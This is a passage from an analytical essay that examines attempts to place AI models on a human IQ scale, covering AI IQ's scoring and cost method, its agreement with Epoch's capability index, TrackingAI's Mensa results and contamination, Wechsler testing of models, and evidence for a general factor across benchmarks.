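Both penalties are well above the measured averages. However, none of these experiments tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on emotional role-plays, and judges differ widely. On one set of tasks, *UDA* (2025) reports biases from −38%, for a judge that underrated its own answers, to +90%. The choice of judge can also affect scores for reasons other than favouritism. Kargi and Salinas note that Gemini 2.5's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark was 79% with one judge and 49% with another, a shift of roughly 236 Elo points. They also found that AI judges tend to exaggerate the distance between weak and strong models, so a modest preference might be worth more points on EQ-Bench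 than in human votes. A true bias of 200 points is therefore possible, but the available evidence suggests a smaller one, and 300 is even less likely.

Shea could replace the guess with a measurement by having judges from several other companies compare the same transcripts and seeing how far the Anthropic models fall. EQ-Bench's software accepts almost any model as the judge. EQ-Bench estimates that judging costs $10 to $20 per model, so one new judge of similar price would cost $500 to $1,000 for 50 models. People would also have to rate a sample, since AI judges may share tastes that people do not. The EQ-Bench project has looked at this kind of problem before, in an older leaderboard for AI judges of creative writing on its *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs*, which has columns for "self bias" and "family bias".

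Too small a penalty could explain Opus 4.7's first place at launch only if the judge's true bias was above 200 points. If the bias was closer to 60, Opus 4.7's EQ score should have been even higher. The positions of Anthropic's other models are less certain, because a few EQ points can move a model past several rivals where scores are close.

### Effective cost

AI companies charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word, and usually ask more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Shea's launch measure started with the list price of 2 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens. He multiplied this by a usage factor, which is higher for models that tend to use more tokens for the same work:

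effective cost = (2 × input price + 1 × output price) × usage factor

with both prices per million tokens. At launch, the effective cost was over $50 for Opus 4.7 and over $30 for GPT-5.5, VentureBeat reported. Several mid-range models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, cost about $1 to $5. GPT-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI lets anyone download, cost about $0.20, less than 1/250 of the figure for Opus 4.7.

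The usage factor corrects a flaw in price lists. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it writes pages of reasoning before each answer. In *Intelligence Per Dollar*, Tunguz cites a Microsoft model that scored 71.6 on SWE-bench Verified with about a third of the tokens Claude Haiku 4.5 used. At equal prices per token, it would do that work for about a third of the money.

Multiplying the whole bill by one factor is still a simplification. Suppose a model's input and output each cost $12 for the standard task. If it produces twice as much output as other models from the same amount of input, the true cost is $36, but doubling the whole bill gives $48. The measure also leaves out failed attempts. A model that costs $5 per attempt and succeeds one time in four costs $20 per finished task on average, if the user can tell when it has failed and tries again.

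By 28 May 2026, Shea had changed the standard task to 1 million tokens of each kind. This lowers the cost of every model that charges for input, and it lowers some costs more than others. Two models with invented prices and the same usage factor of 1 show how the order can change:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $6 | $2 |
| Price per million output tokens | $12 | $18 |
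| Cost at launch (2 million in, 1 million out) | $24 | $22 |
| Cost on 28 May (1 million in, 1 million out) | $18 | $20 |

Model B is cheaper under the launch rule and Model A under the later one, although neither company has changed its prices. Neither mix suits every buyer. A law firm that uses a model to turn long contracts into short summaries, for example, may use 20 input tokens for every output token, and at that ratio Model B would cost $58 and Model A $132. A buyer with a bill from past work can put its own token counts into the formula.

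## The case for a single familiar scale

In May 2026, a company could choose from more than 50 leading AI models, sold by at least 14 developers. Each developer publishes its own benchmark results and often picks the ones that make its model look good, as VentureBeat noted. If one developer reports a coding test and another a mathematics exam, a buyer can't tell from those results which model is stronger. Shea uses the same list of benchmarks for every model.

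That argument would support any combined index, but the IQ scale is also familiar. Most readers know roughly that 100 is average and 130 is unusually high, but few could say whether 159 on the Epoch Capabilities Index is a good score. Epoch AI sets that index's scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so its numbers mean little to someone who doesn't know those models.

Horsepower is a comparable unit. Early buyers of steam engines knew what a horse could do, so the unit was useful to them even though an engine doesn't resemble a horse. The site's documentation likewise describes IQ as a frame of reference and "not a claim of equivalence". A supporter can therefore accept that a model has no IQ in the human sense and still find the scale useful. The comparison makes AI IQ look slightly more rigorous than it is, however, because one horsepower is a fixed rate of work, while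 the meaning of an AI IQ point depends on Shea's calibration curves.

The supporters VentureBeat quoted from X mostly praised the site's convenience. The technology commentator Thibaut Mélen found it "much easier to understand model progress" this way than from another giant leaderboard table. Brian Vellmure, a business strategist, wrote that the scores matched his personal experience. Another user said the score for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 matched his, since he considered it a better workhorse than the older Opus 4.5. VentureBeat concluded that AI IQ was partly opaque and could mislead, but that reading through dozens of developers' tables was worse.

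Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, was less impressed. "I'm not sure what this type of IQ benchmarking tells us," he said. He thought the scores would matter if buyers came to rely on them, but that buyers didn't yet truly rely on any AI benchmark. His doubt is fair, because a chart can be easy to read without improving anyone's decision. Vellmure's experience is some evidence that the scores are sensible, but people who follow AI closely have usually seen the same benchmark results that Shea uses. A better test would check whether buyers who see the scores choose models that do better on the buyers' own work, but nobody appears to have run one.

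### The scores at launch

On the charts of 13 May 2026, the five leading models scored between about 129 (Opus 4.6) and 136 (GPT-5.5). The leading Chinese models (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.6 and MiniMax-M2.7) scored roughly 112 to 118, and OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b scored around 107.

These scores are approximate, and press reports differ slightly. Some coverage gave GPT-5.5's score only as "mid-130s", and VentureBeat put the top of the trend line at 135 but GPT-5.5 at 136. These differences don't matter when comparing GPT-5.5 with Kimi K2.6, but they are as large as the one-point gap between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

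Commentators concluded from the charts that the best models had converged and that AI had improved at a remarkable pace. Both patterns could be products of Shea's method, so it helps to compare his scores with a scale he did not build.

### Whether the leading models have converged

Low ceilings could make the best models look closer than they are. If two models get nearly full marks on a test with a low ceiling, their implied IQs will be almost the same, even if a harder test would separate them. The ECI has no hand-set ceilings, because Epoch AI fits the index's curves to the results of many models. The table compares the two scales, using ECI scores Epoch AI published from its 1 September 2026 data. The last column rescales the ECI so that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.5 match their AI IQ scores of 75 and 136, which makes one ECI point equal to about 1.87 IQ points.

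| Model | AI IQ, May 2026 | ECI | 90% interval for the ECI | ECI converted to IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 136 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 | 136 (fixed) |
| Opus 4.7 | 132 | 155.9 | 154.1–157.7 | 131 |
| GPT-5.4 | 131 | 156.5 | 154.6–158.4 | 132 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 131 | 154.6 | 152.5–157.1 | 128 |
| Opus 4.6 | 129 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 | 129 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 112–118 | 151.0 | 149.4–152.6 | 122 |
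| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 112–118 | 146.5 | 144.8–147.7 | 113 |
| GLM-5 | 112–118 | 146.2 | 144.5–147.9 | 113 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 112–118 | 146.0 | 138.5–147.9 | 112 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 107 | 136.8 | 127.5–139.4 | 95 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75 | 126.0 | 120.9–127.4 | 75 (fixed) |

The five leaders are seven points apart on AI IQ and eight on the converted ECI, so Shea's ceilings can't have squeezed them together by much. The two scales also agree closely on lower-scoring models. Of the nine models whose position the conversion does not fix, seven come out within three points of their AI IQ score or inside the reported range. The clear exception is gpt-oss-20b, since even the top of its interval converts to only 100. This agreement supports AI IQ better than the comments on X do, because it suggests that Shea's hand-set curves space most models about as a statistical fit would. The support is not fully independent,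 since both scales combine public benchmarks and probably share several.

The order of the top five models remains uncertain despite the agreement on spacing. GPT-5.5's interval overlaps with those of the other four, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which shares third place on AI IQ, is last of the five on the ECI. A buyer can use the scale to tell the leaders from the models 15 or 20 points below them, but it is a poor guide to choosing between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

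The choice of models also affects how close the leading models' scores look. The launch scores that VentureBeat reported do not include GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on the same day as GPT-5.5 and Epoch AI rates three ECI points higher. Including it would widen the spread among the leaders from about four ECI points to seven.

The leading companies' best models are also close in votes by people. On Arena's leaderboard in March 2026, Anthropic's best model had an Elo score of 1,503, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). By the Elo formula, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means winning about 53% of the votes between their two models. However, many visitors probably ask for things that all four models do well, and votes on those requests are weak evidence of which model is best at hard problems.

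VentureBeat wrote that the gap between the top models had "never been smaller". Epoch AI found that GPT-4 was first on the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that no later model has stayed there for much more than three months. This seems to support VentureBeat's claim, but faster progress can also shorten the time a model stays first, even if its lead in points is just as large. When the best models gain 6 points a year, as they did in GPT-4's time, a rival needs eight months to make up a four-point lead. At the more recent rate of 14 points a year, it needs three and a half.

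The cluster of May 2026 was also partly temporary. The top ten models in Epoch AI's *Models*, which lists releases up to early September 2026, have ECI scores from 158 to 166. Six are from OpenAI and four from Anthropic. Google, which had a model in the leading group on Shea's charts, has none in the top ten.

How close the Chinese models seem depends heavily on the tests. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, entered Artificial Analysis's index in fourth place. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reported that the model lost that position about a week later, when Artificial Analysis revised the index. Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, and it sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Several of the Chinese models on Shea's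 chart are open-weight, including GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so their scores of 112 to 118 may be somewhat too high.

An average can hide large differences even when every test is sound. On the corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the problems and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. That tier made up a sixteenth of the composite in AI IQ's launch version. If Shea's curve gave Fable 5 a generous 16 extra IQ points for its lead, its composite would rise by one point. The composite would barely reflect a lead of 13 percentage points that a mathematics department would care about.

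### Sixty points in 30 months

Shea's chart of progress over time starts with GPT-4 Turbo in October 2023, at an estimated IQ of about 75. By the spring of 2026, the best models had reached about 135, a gain of 60 points in 30 months, or 24 points a year.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested a slower rate in February 2025. He said AI seemed to gain about one standard deviation of IQ, or 15 points, each year, but added that this was a feeling and not scientifically accurate. Several experts objected to the comparison with IQ. At Altman's rate, a model that started at 75 would have reached only 112 or 113 after 30 months, about where Shea placed the weaker Chinese models at launch.

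The two rates may differ partly because progress sped up. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best ECI score rose by 6 points a year before then and by 14 points a year afterward, or about 11 and 26 IQ points a year using the table's conversion. Altman had seen only the first few months of the faster period. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to o1 in December 2024, the best ECI score rose by the equivalent of about 17 IQ points a year, so his guess was quite close for the models he knew.

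In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. Models on that test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. Still, a chart built mainly from tasks that developers train for may show faster progress than a user with unusual tasks would notice.

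The yearly rate also depends on the starting date. GPT-4 has almost the same ECI score as GPT-4 Turbo but came out earlier, in March 2023. If Shea's chart had begun with GPT-4 at an IQ of 75, the same 60-point rise would have taken 37 months, a rate of just over 19 points a year.

GPT-4 Turbo's score of 75 is the weakest part of the trend. Only about 1 person in 21 has an IQ below 75. Several of the launch benchmarks did not exist in 2023, and their makers chose tasks that much newer models failed. GPT-4 Turbo would presumably score close to zero on those, so its composite depends heavily on the IQ that Shea's curves assign to a score near zero. An average adult would also get almost nothing right on Humanity's Last Exam, so it is strange to infer a low IQ from failing it.

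If Shea had set the lower ends of his curves so that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95 and GPT-5.5 still scored 136, the models could have kept the same order, but the rise would have been 41 points in 30 months. That is about 16 points a year, nearly Altman's figure. The ECI confirms that the models of 2026 are far better than those of 2023, but the rate of 24 points a year depends on where Shea set his curves. The converted ECI rates have the same weakness, because the conversion relies on Shea's score of 75.

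The latest available AI IQ scores date from 13 May 2026, so they do not cover Claude Fable 5, released in June, or GPT-5.6, released in July. If the relation between ECI and AI IQ still held, Fable 5's ECI of 162.5 would correspond to an IQ of about 143, and the ECI of 166 for OpenAI's best September model would correspond to about 150. Shea's ceilings may not allow scores that high. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports an "IQ" of 136 for GPT-5.6, but that score comes from a separate site, TrackingAI, which gives models IQ-test questions. It matches GPT-5.5's launch score on AI IQ only by coincidence.

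## The case for testing models and people on the same questions

VentureBeat quoted a question on X from Shubham Sharma, who thought a Mensa-grade test would be the most accurate way to compare models with people. An IQ score gets its meaning from a norm sample that answered the same questions. If a model takes a test that has been normed on people, the table for converting its answers into a score already exists, so nobody has to set calibration curves by hand.

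Maxim Lott, an American journalist, had been doing roughly this for two years when Sharma asked. On his website TrackingAI, Lott publishes the scores of more than 30 models on a test from Mensa Norway, a branch of the high-IQ society. He also gives the models a second set of questions that he keeps offline.

### How TrackingAI gets its scores

Anyone can take the Mensa Norway test online. It has 35 puzzles and a 25-minute limit. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one missing, and the test-taker picks the shape that completes the pattern. The British psychologist John Raven devised this kind of puzzle in 1936, and psychologists widely regard it as one of the best single measures of general ability in people. The puzzles require no vocabulary or factual knowledge.

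Chatbots failed when Lott first showed them the puzzles as images, but he noticed that GPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a picture it had misread. So he described every puzzle in words, precisely enough that a clever blind person could draw it, as he explained in *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024). GPT-4 then averaged 13 right answers over two attempts, which gave it an IQ of 85. Lott now gives some models the descriptions and others the original pictures. He tests them weekly and reports the average of the last seven attempts.

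The published scores fit a straight line:

IQ = 46 + 3 × (number of right answers)

Thirteen right answers give an IQ of 85, and 35 give 151. If each puzzle has six options, random guessing gets 5.8 right on average, which gives 63.5, the figure Lott calculated.

Mensa Norway gives people scores only between 85 and 145, which on Lott's line correspond to 13 to 33 right answers. Lott extends the line at both ends, so a model with a perfect score on the puzzles gets an IQ of 151, where a person would get 145. On the normal curve, about 1 person in 741 reaches 145 and about 1 in 3,000 reaches 151, so two more right answers make the score about four times as rare. Mensa Norway does not claim to measure that difference in people. At the top of the scale, Lott relies on his own extrapolation, much as Shea relies on his curves.

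### The scores from 2024 to 2026

| Date | Model | Public test | Offline test |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | GPT-4 | 85 | |
| September 2024 | o1 | 120 | lower, but still first |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 116 |
| September 2025 | Best model on each test | about 140 | about 125 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 150 | |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro and Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | | 130 |
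| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 145 (in September) | 136 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (vision version) | 151 | |

The public test can't measure further improvement in AI models, because two of them already get the top score of 151. On 26 September 2026, *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and the vision version of GPT-6 Astra had answered all 35 puzzles correctly in seven attempts in a row.

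The offline record rose more slowly. From October 2025 to early July 2026, no model scored above 130. Then several versions of GPT-5.6 reached 136, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026). Claude Fable 5 was second with 130, and the next models scored between 117 and 123.

*IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, a paper by Jaš and Gams presented in October 2025, extended the trends on both tests. It projected an offline score of 140 for June 2026, only four points above what GPT-5.6 scored a month later. It also projected a score of 170 on the public test by September 2026, which is impossible because the test has 35 puzzles worth three points each.

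Small differences on the public test mean little. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported a record in April 2026, but a month later the same model's score was 145. By the formula, an average of 150 over seven attempts at the 35 puzzles means two or three wrong answers out of 245, and 145 means 14. Repeating the test reduces the effect of luck on each puzzle but doesn't add new puzzles, so seven attempts still show only how reliably a model solves these 35.

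The choice of test also affects which company looks strongest. Grok-4.20 shared first place on the public test in May 2026, when no Grok model was in the top five on Shea's chart.

### The gap between the public and offline tests

Lott wrote the offline questions after o1's jump to 120 in September 2024. He wanted to rule out the possibility that the Mensa puzzles had been in the model's training data, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. Every model did worse on the new questions, but o1 kept a large lead, the newsletter What's brewing in AI reported. This is good evidence that o1 was better at such puzzles, though it doesn't settle what its exact score should have been.

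The size of the drop is harder to interpret. In April 2025, o3 scored 20 points lower offline than on the public test, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. Contamination is an obvious possible explanation. The Mensa puzzles have been online for years, people discuss the answers, and Lott published some of his verbal descriptions as examples. The NetEase article prints puzzle 33, one of the hardest, with its answer, so a model trained on later web pages may have seen it in training.

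Jaš and Gams favour this explanation. Their stronger reason is that older models hold up well against newer ones on the public test, while nearly all the best offline scores belong to recent models. But an easier public test would produce the same pattern without any contamination, because old and new models would both get most of it right. Their other reason, that public scores rose faster than offline ones, is weak, since the best public score rose by about 60 points between May 2024 and September 2025 and the best offline score by about 55.

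The offline set may well be harder, as CryptoSlate describes it. CryptoSlate also mentions that models may be familiar with the format of the public test. A model that has seen thousands of Raven-style puzzles in training may have learned the usual tricks (shapes that rotate, lines that cancel out) without having seen the Mensa answers, just as people improve with practice.

Lott's descriptions could also make public scores higher than offline scores, if he happens to describe the Mensa puzzles more helpfully than the offline ones. Anyone who puts a puzzle into words has to choose which details to mention, and mentioning the right ones solves part of the puzzle.

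The results on individual puzzles count against the idea that models have memorised the answers. According to 网易, nearly every model solved the first ten puzzles, five solved the last one, and only two solved puzzle 33. A model that had memorised all the answers would do as well on puzzle 33 as on puzzle 3, so contamination is at most partial for most models. This argument doesn't apply to the two models with perfect scores, which could have come from either reasoning or memory.

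The gap between public and offline scores has shrunk since 2025. It was 20 points for o3 and is nine for GPT-5.6 Sol, comparing its July offline score with its September public score. Better reasoning on new puzzles would explain this, but so would the public test's maximum score of 151, because a model that scores 136 offline can score at most 15 points higher on the public test.

Giving both tests to a group of people could settle much of this. If they also scored 10 or 20 points lower offline, the offline set would be harder or its scoring stricter, and contamination would not be needed to explain the models' gap. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would be awkward because anyone who saw the private questions could leak them.

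This is a serious problem for Sharma's proposal. He wants a test with human norms, and such a test is most useful for AI if its questions are secret. Test publishers such as Pearson can offer both norms and secrecy because they pay for a norm sample and control who sees the material. People have taken Lott's public test, but as far as is known, no representative sample has taken the private one. The offline score of 136 is better evidence of reasoning, but its place on the human scale is less certain than that of a public score below 145.

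### A program of 960 lines

Even a secret test with excellent norms might not show that a model has the ability the test measures in people. In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe described a program that scored around the human average on several IQ tests, and above 100 on some. It had about 960 lines of Perl code and a list of 25,143 words. It began as a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester.

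The program handled a few common types of question. To continue the series 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, it looked for a rule such as "double the number and subtract one", which gives 65. In 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, each number from the third onward is the sum of the previous two plus two, so the next is 32. It used the word list to find beginnings or endings that complete several words. For question types it did not cover, Sanghi and Dowe gave the program the score that random guessing would earn on average.

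Sanghi and Dowe's program could do nothing except answer IQ test questions. A person who continues number series as well as the average adult can almost certainly also follow a recipe, plan a journey and explain a joke, so a psychologist can learn a good deal from a few dozen short questions. The same answers from the program were not evidence that it could do any of those other things. Sanghi and Dowe wanted to show that ordinary IQ tests are not suited to machines.

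Modern language models are a much better case than the Perl program. Nobody wrote Claude or GPT-5.6 to solve Mensa puzzles, and both can do many other things. But the evidence for their range comes from elsewhere, such as the benchmarks in Shea's composite. A score on pattern puzzles can't establish it alone, and a developer could raise a model's TrackingAI score by training it heavily on such puzzles without improving it at anything else.

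### When a model sits a broader test

One answer is to use a full IQ test instead of 35 puzzles of one type. A Finnish psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal parts of the Wechsler test in March 2023 and described the results in Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*. ChatGPT got full marks for defining "gadget" and reached the maximum on the general-knowledge questions. It scored a verbal IQ of 155, but it could not answer a riddle asking for the name of the father of Sebastian's children.

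In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) adapted 11 parts of the fourth edition of the Wechsler test for six models from 2024 or slightly earlier. Clinical psychologists scored the answers against human norms. The researchers had to leave out tasks that require a hand, such as arranging blocks, so they could not score processing speed.

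On verbal comprehension and working memory, the models mostly scored as well as the top 2% of people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 on the verbal part, and several models reached the maximum of 150 on memory. On visual reasoning, five of the six were in the bottom 1%, and the sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 81. A psychologist who used only the vocabulary questions or only the picture puzzles would have called these models either brilliant or severely impaired, depending on the test. TrackingAI's scores come from one type of puzzle, so they could mislead in the same way.

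The Wechsler results also cast doubt on whether the models Lott tested and the people who took Mensa's test answered the same questions. In March 2024, Claude 3 scored just above 100 on puzzles that Lott had put into words, while the people whose results set the scale had to look at the pictures. Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in that family, scored in the bottom 1% on the Wechsler picture tasks. The puzzles differ, but a gap that wide suggests that most of the difficulty was in seeing the shapes, which Lott's descriptions had made unnecessary.

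Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested this more directly with balance-scale puzzles, in which a model has to work out the weights of various shapes. One version used words and the other used images, but the mathematics was the same. Across successive versions of Google's Gemini, scores on the word version became nearly perfect, while scores on the image version improved much more slowly. PsyPost reported that other research also found large differences between question formats when models took traditional IQ tests.

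The problem is smaller for the newest vision models, whose questions are now close to the ones people get. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) reports that in June 2025, the ten best scores on the Mensa test all belonged to versions that read descriptions of the pictures. A year later, the vision version of GPT-5.6 matched the others at 136 offline, and one of the two perfect scores in September 2026 came from a model that looked at the pictures.

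The memory tasks in the Wechsler test ask people to repeat or rearrange at most eight or nine items, which is now too few to distinguish one model from another. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues therefore wrote sequences of up to 1,600 items and scored models against other models. The longer test can distinguish models, but its scores no longer show how they compare with people, which was the reason for using a human test.

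### Reading an IQ off the rarity of an achievement

A proposal from August 2026 would place models on the human IQ scale without using an IQ test. The method is to take something a model has achieved, count how few people can match it, and find the IQ that is equally rare on the bell curve.

Mathematics competitions suit the method because their organisers publish how many people reach each level. The proposal counts Americans and compares them with the roughly 4.1 million people born in the country each year:

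| Achievement | Americans per year | Rarity | "Math-IQ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying for the AIME | about 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 |
| Place on the International Mathematical Olympiad team | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 |
| Gold medal at the Olympiad | about 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 |
| Perfect score at the Olympiad | about 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 |

In July 2026, AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got perfect scores at the Olympiad, so by this method their mathematical IQ is at least 177.

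The Olympiad is arguably a better way to test models and people on the same questions than Mensa Norway. The systems solved the same problems as the human contestants and had the same official marking. The problems are new each year, so contamination is far less likely than with a test that has been online for years.

The conversion to IQ is much weaker. It treats everyone who did not get a perfect score as someone who could not have, but most people never enter a mathematics competition. Suppose only 1 in 100 people with enough talent takes up competition mathematics and trains for years. Then 50 Americans per birth year, instead of 0.5, could have earned a perfect score, and the corresponding IQ falls from 177 to about 163. The true share is unknown, so 177 is more precise than the evidence supports.

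The problem is even clearer with a place on the team. Each country may send six contestants, whatever its size. Six out of 4.1 million gives an IQ of 170, but in a country with 60,000 births a year, six contestants are 1 in 10,000, which gives 156. The method would score two equally good contestants 14 points apart because their countries differ in size.

A rare achievement also doesn't imply an equally rare level of general ability. A perfect Olympiad score takes talent, years of training, good teachers and a good day. If results in such contests had a correlation of 0.7 with IQ (an invented figure), people with 1-in-8-million results would have an average IQ of about 154, not 177. Astral Codex Ten's *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs* describes a similar error on a popular website that converted percentiles on the SAT, an American college admission test, directly into IQ scores. In any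 case, no IQ test can check a score of 177. *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)* puts the limit of reliable scores at about 155, even with the extended Wechsler tables.

The label "Math-IQ" avoids some of these objections, since it refers only to a rank in mathematics. But the same method can assign an IQ to any narrow skill. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster than any of the world's 8 billion people, and a rank of 1 in 8 billion corresponds to an IQ of 195.

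## The case that AI has no IQ

A person's IQ score is a fair guide to how that person will do at school or at work, but a pocket calculator's rank in multiplication doesn't indicate what else it can do. Critics who hold that AI has no IQ deny that a model's score is informative in the way a person's is. If they are right, Shea can't solve the problem by drawing better calibration curves, because any single number on the IQ scale would lead readers to expect abilities that a model may lack.

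By 2023, before AI IQ existed, the argument was roughly that if AI systems had something like an IQ, a test could measure it and experts would agree on where current systems stood. Instead, they disagreed about whether the best ones had reached the level of a dog, a typical adult or a junior programmer. In people, results on a few mental tests predict results on others, but nobody had established such correlations for AI, and each larger model surprised its own developers. AI also gained abilities in an order that would make no sense for a person. Programs mastered chess, and later wrote fluent essays, before they could reliably follow simple orders. Image generators that rivalled skilled painters drew hands with extra fingers, and models that wrote rhyming verse miscounted the letter i in "inconspicuous". Finally, developers were adding tools and extra training to their models, so it was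 becoming unclear exactly which system a score would describe.

This argument concerns both comparisons between models and comparisons with people. Even if the tasks that are easy for models could differ wildly from those that are easy for people, a model that beats another at chess problems might also beat it at essays. Research since 2023 has shown that models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and has confirmed that their pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one.

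### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the most general version of the argument, a philosophical one, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to list or weight them. A formula could score a system's intelligence at 3.56, but an equally plausible formula would give a very different score. Shea's revision of his scale is a small example, since he moved from four dimensions to five within 16 days and could defend either choice.

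Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman performance at some tasks with errors that few people would make. They accept that performance on IQ puzzles may correlate with some wider set of abilities in people, but regard this as a fact about humans specifically.

The point about arbitrary weights seems to count against human IQ as well, since test publishers also have to choose their subtests. But the choice hardly matters for human IQ, because people's abilities correlate so closely. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites research in which independently built sets of mental tests ranked people almost identically on general ability, with correlations above 0.95. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this, saying that a single scale throws away a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations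 are weak. Researchers can measure whether they are weak among AI models.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests are positively correlated. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, explained this. The general factor, the statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation, typically explains 40 to 60% of the total variation in people's scores across a set of tests. Psychologists care about it mainly because it also predicts job performance, educational attainment and health.

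A general factor is a pattern in test scores and may not have a single cause. Spearman thought of the general factor, which he called g, as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic, showed that the same correlations appear if every test draws on many small processes and any two tests share some of them. Krakauer calls the pattern "psychometric g" and the supposed cause "psychological g". Finding the pattern in AI models would not prove that they contain one thing called intelligence, though the pattern may still be enough to predict performance.

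The average correlation between tests puts a lower limit on how much variance a single dimension can capture. With K tests and an average correlation of r,

share of variance ≥ (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

A single dimension can always capture at least one test's worth of variance, so it explains 20% of the variance in five tests even when they are unrelated. If the tests have an average correlation of 0.5, it explains 60% of the variance in five tests but only about 52% in 30. A high percentage is therefore less impressive when it comes from a short list of tests.

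### Whether models have one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) were among the first to test whether AI models have a single general ability. They used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden dimensions behind many test results, on models mostly from the GPT-3 generation. They found three dimensions, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling (predicting the next word), and concluded that AI ability is not one thing. A year later the psychologists Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor in a far larger set of models. They preferred to call it achievement, because it resembled learned knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

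Newer work mostly agrees with Ilić and Gignac. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the data behind Epoch's capability index. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used results published by Artificial Analysis, and Krakauer used scores from developers' reports and independent testers. Two of these analyses use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance.

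| Analysis | Models | Tests | Method | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | 82% by three factors (33%, 31% and 17%) |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | About 66% by one factor |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those from 2023 or later, out of 39 | Principal components | About half by one component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% by one factor |
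| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% by one component |

The three factors found in 2023 conflict with the later results less than they seem to. The 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the formula above a single component would have captured at least 58% of the variance. The three factors were also positively correlated. Burnell and colleagues had only 29 models for the 27 tasks, which was little data for deciding how many factors to keep, and they reported that their factor model fit somewhat poorly.

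So the claim that AI abilities don't correlate is wrong. Models have a general factor in the statistical sense, and by most of these percentages it is stronger than the human one. This is a point in Shea's favour, because a reasonable average of benchmarks will not depend much on which ones he picks, at least when the models differ a lot.

### Size, computing power and release date

A strong general factor can also come from the choice of test-takers. Among children aged six to sixteen, scores for vocabulary, arithmetic and throwing distance will correlate strongly if age is ignored, because older children do better at all three. IQ tests avoid this by comparing people only with others of the same age. Nobody does the same for AI models, and these studies mix small models with large ones and old models with new ones.

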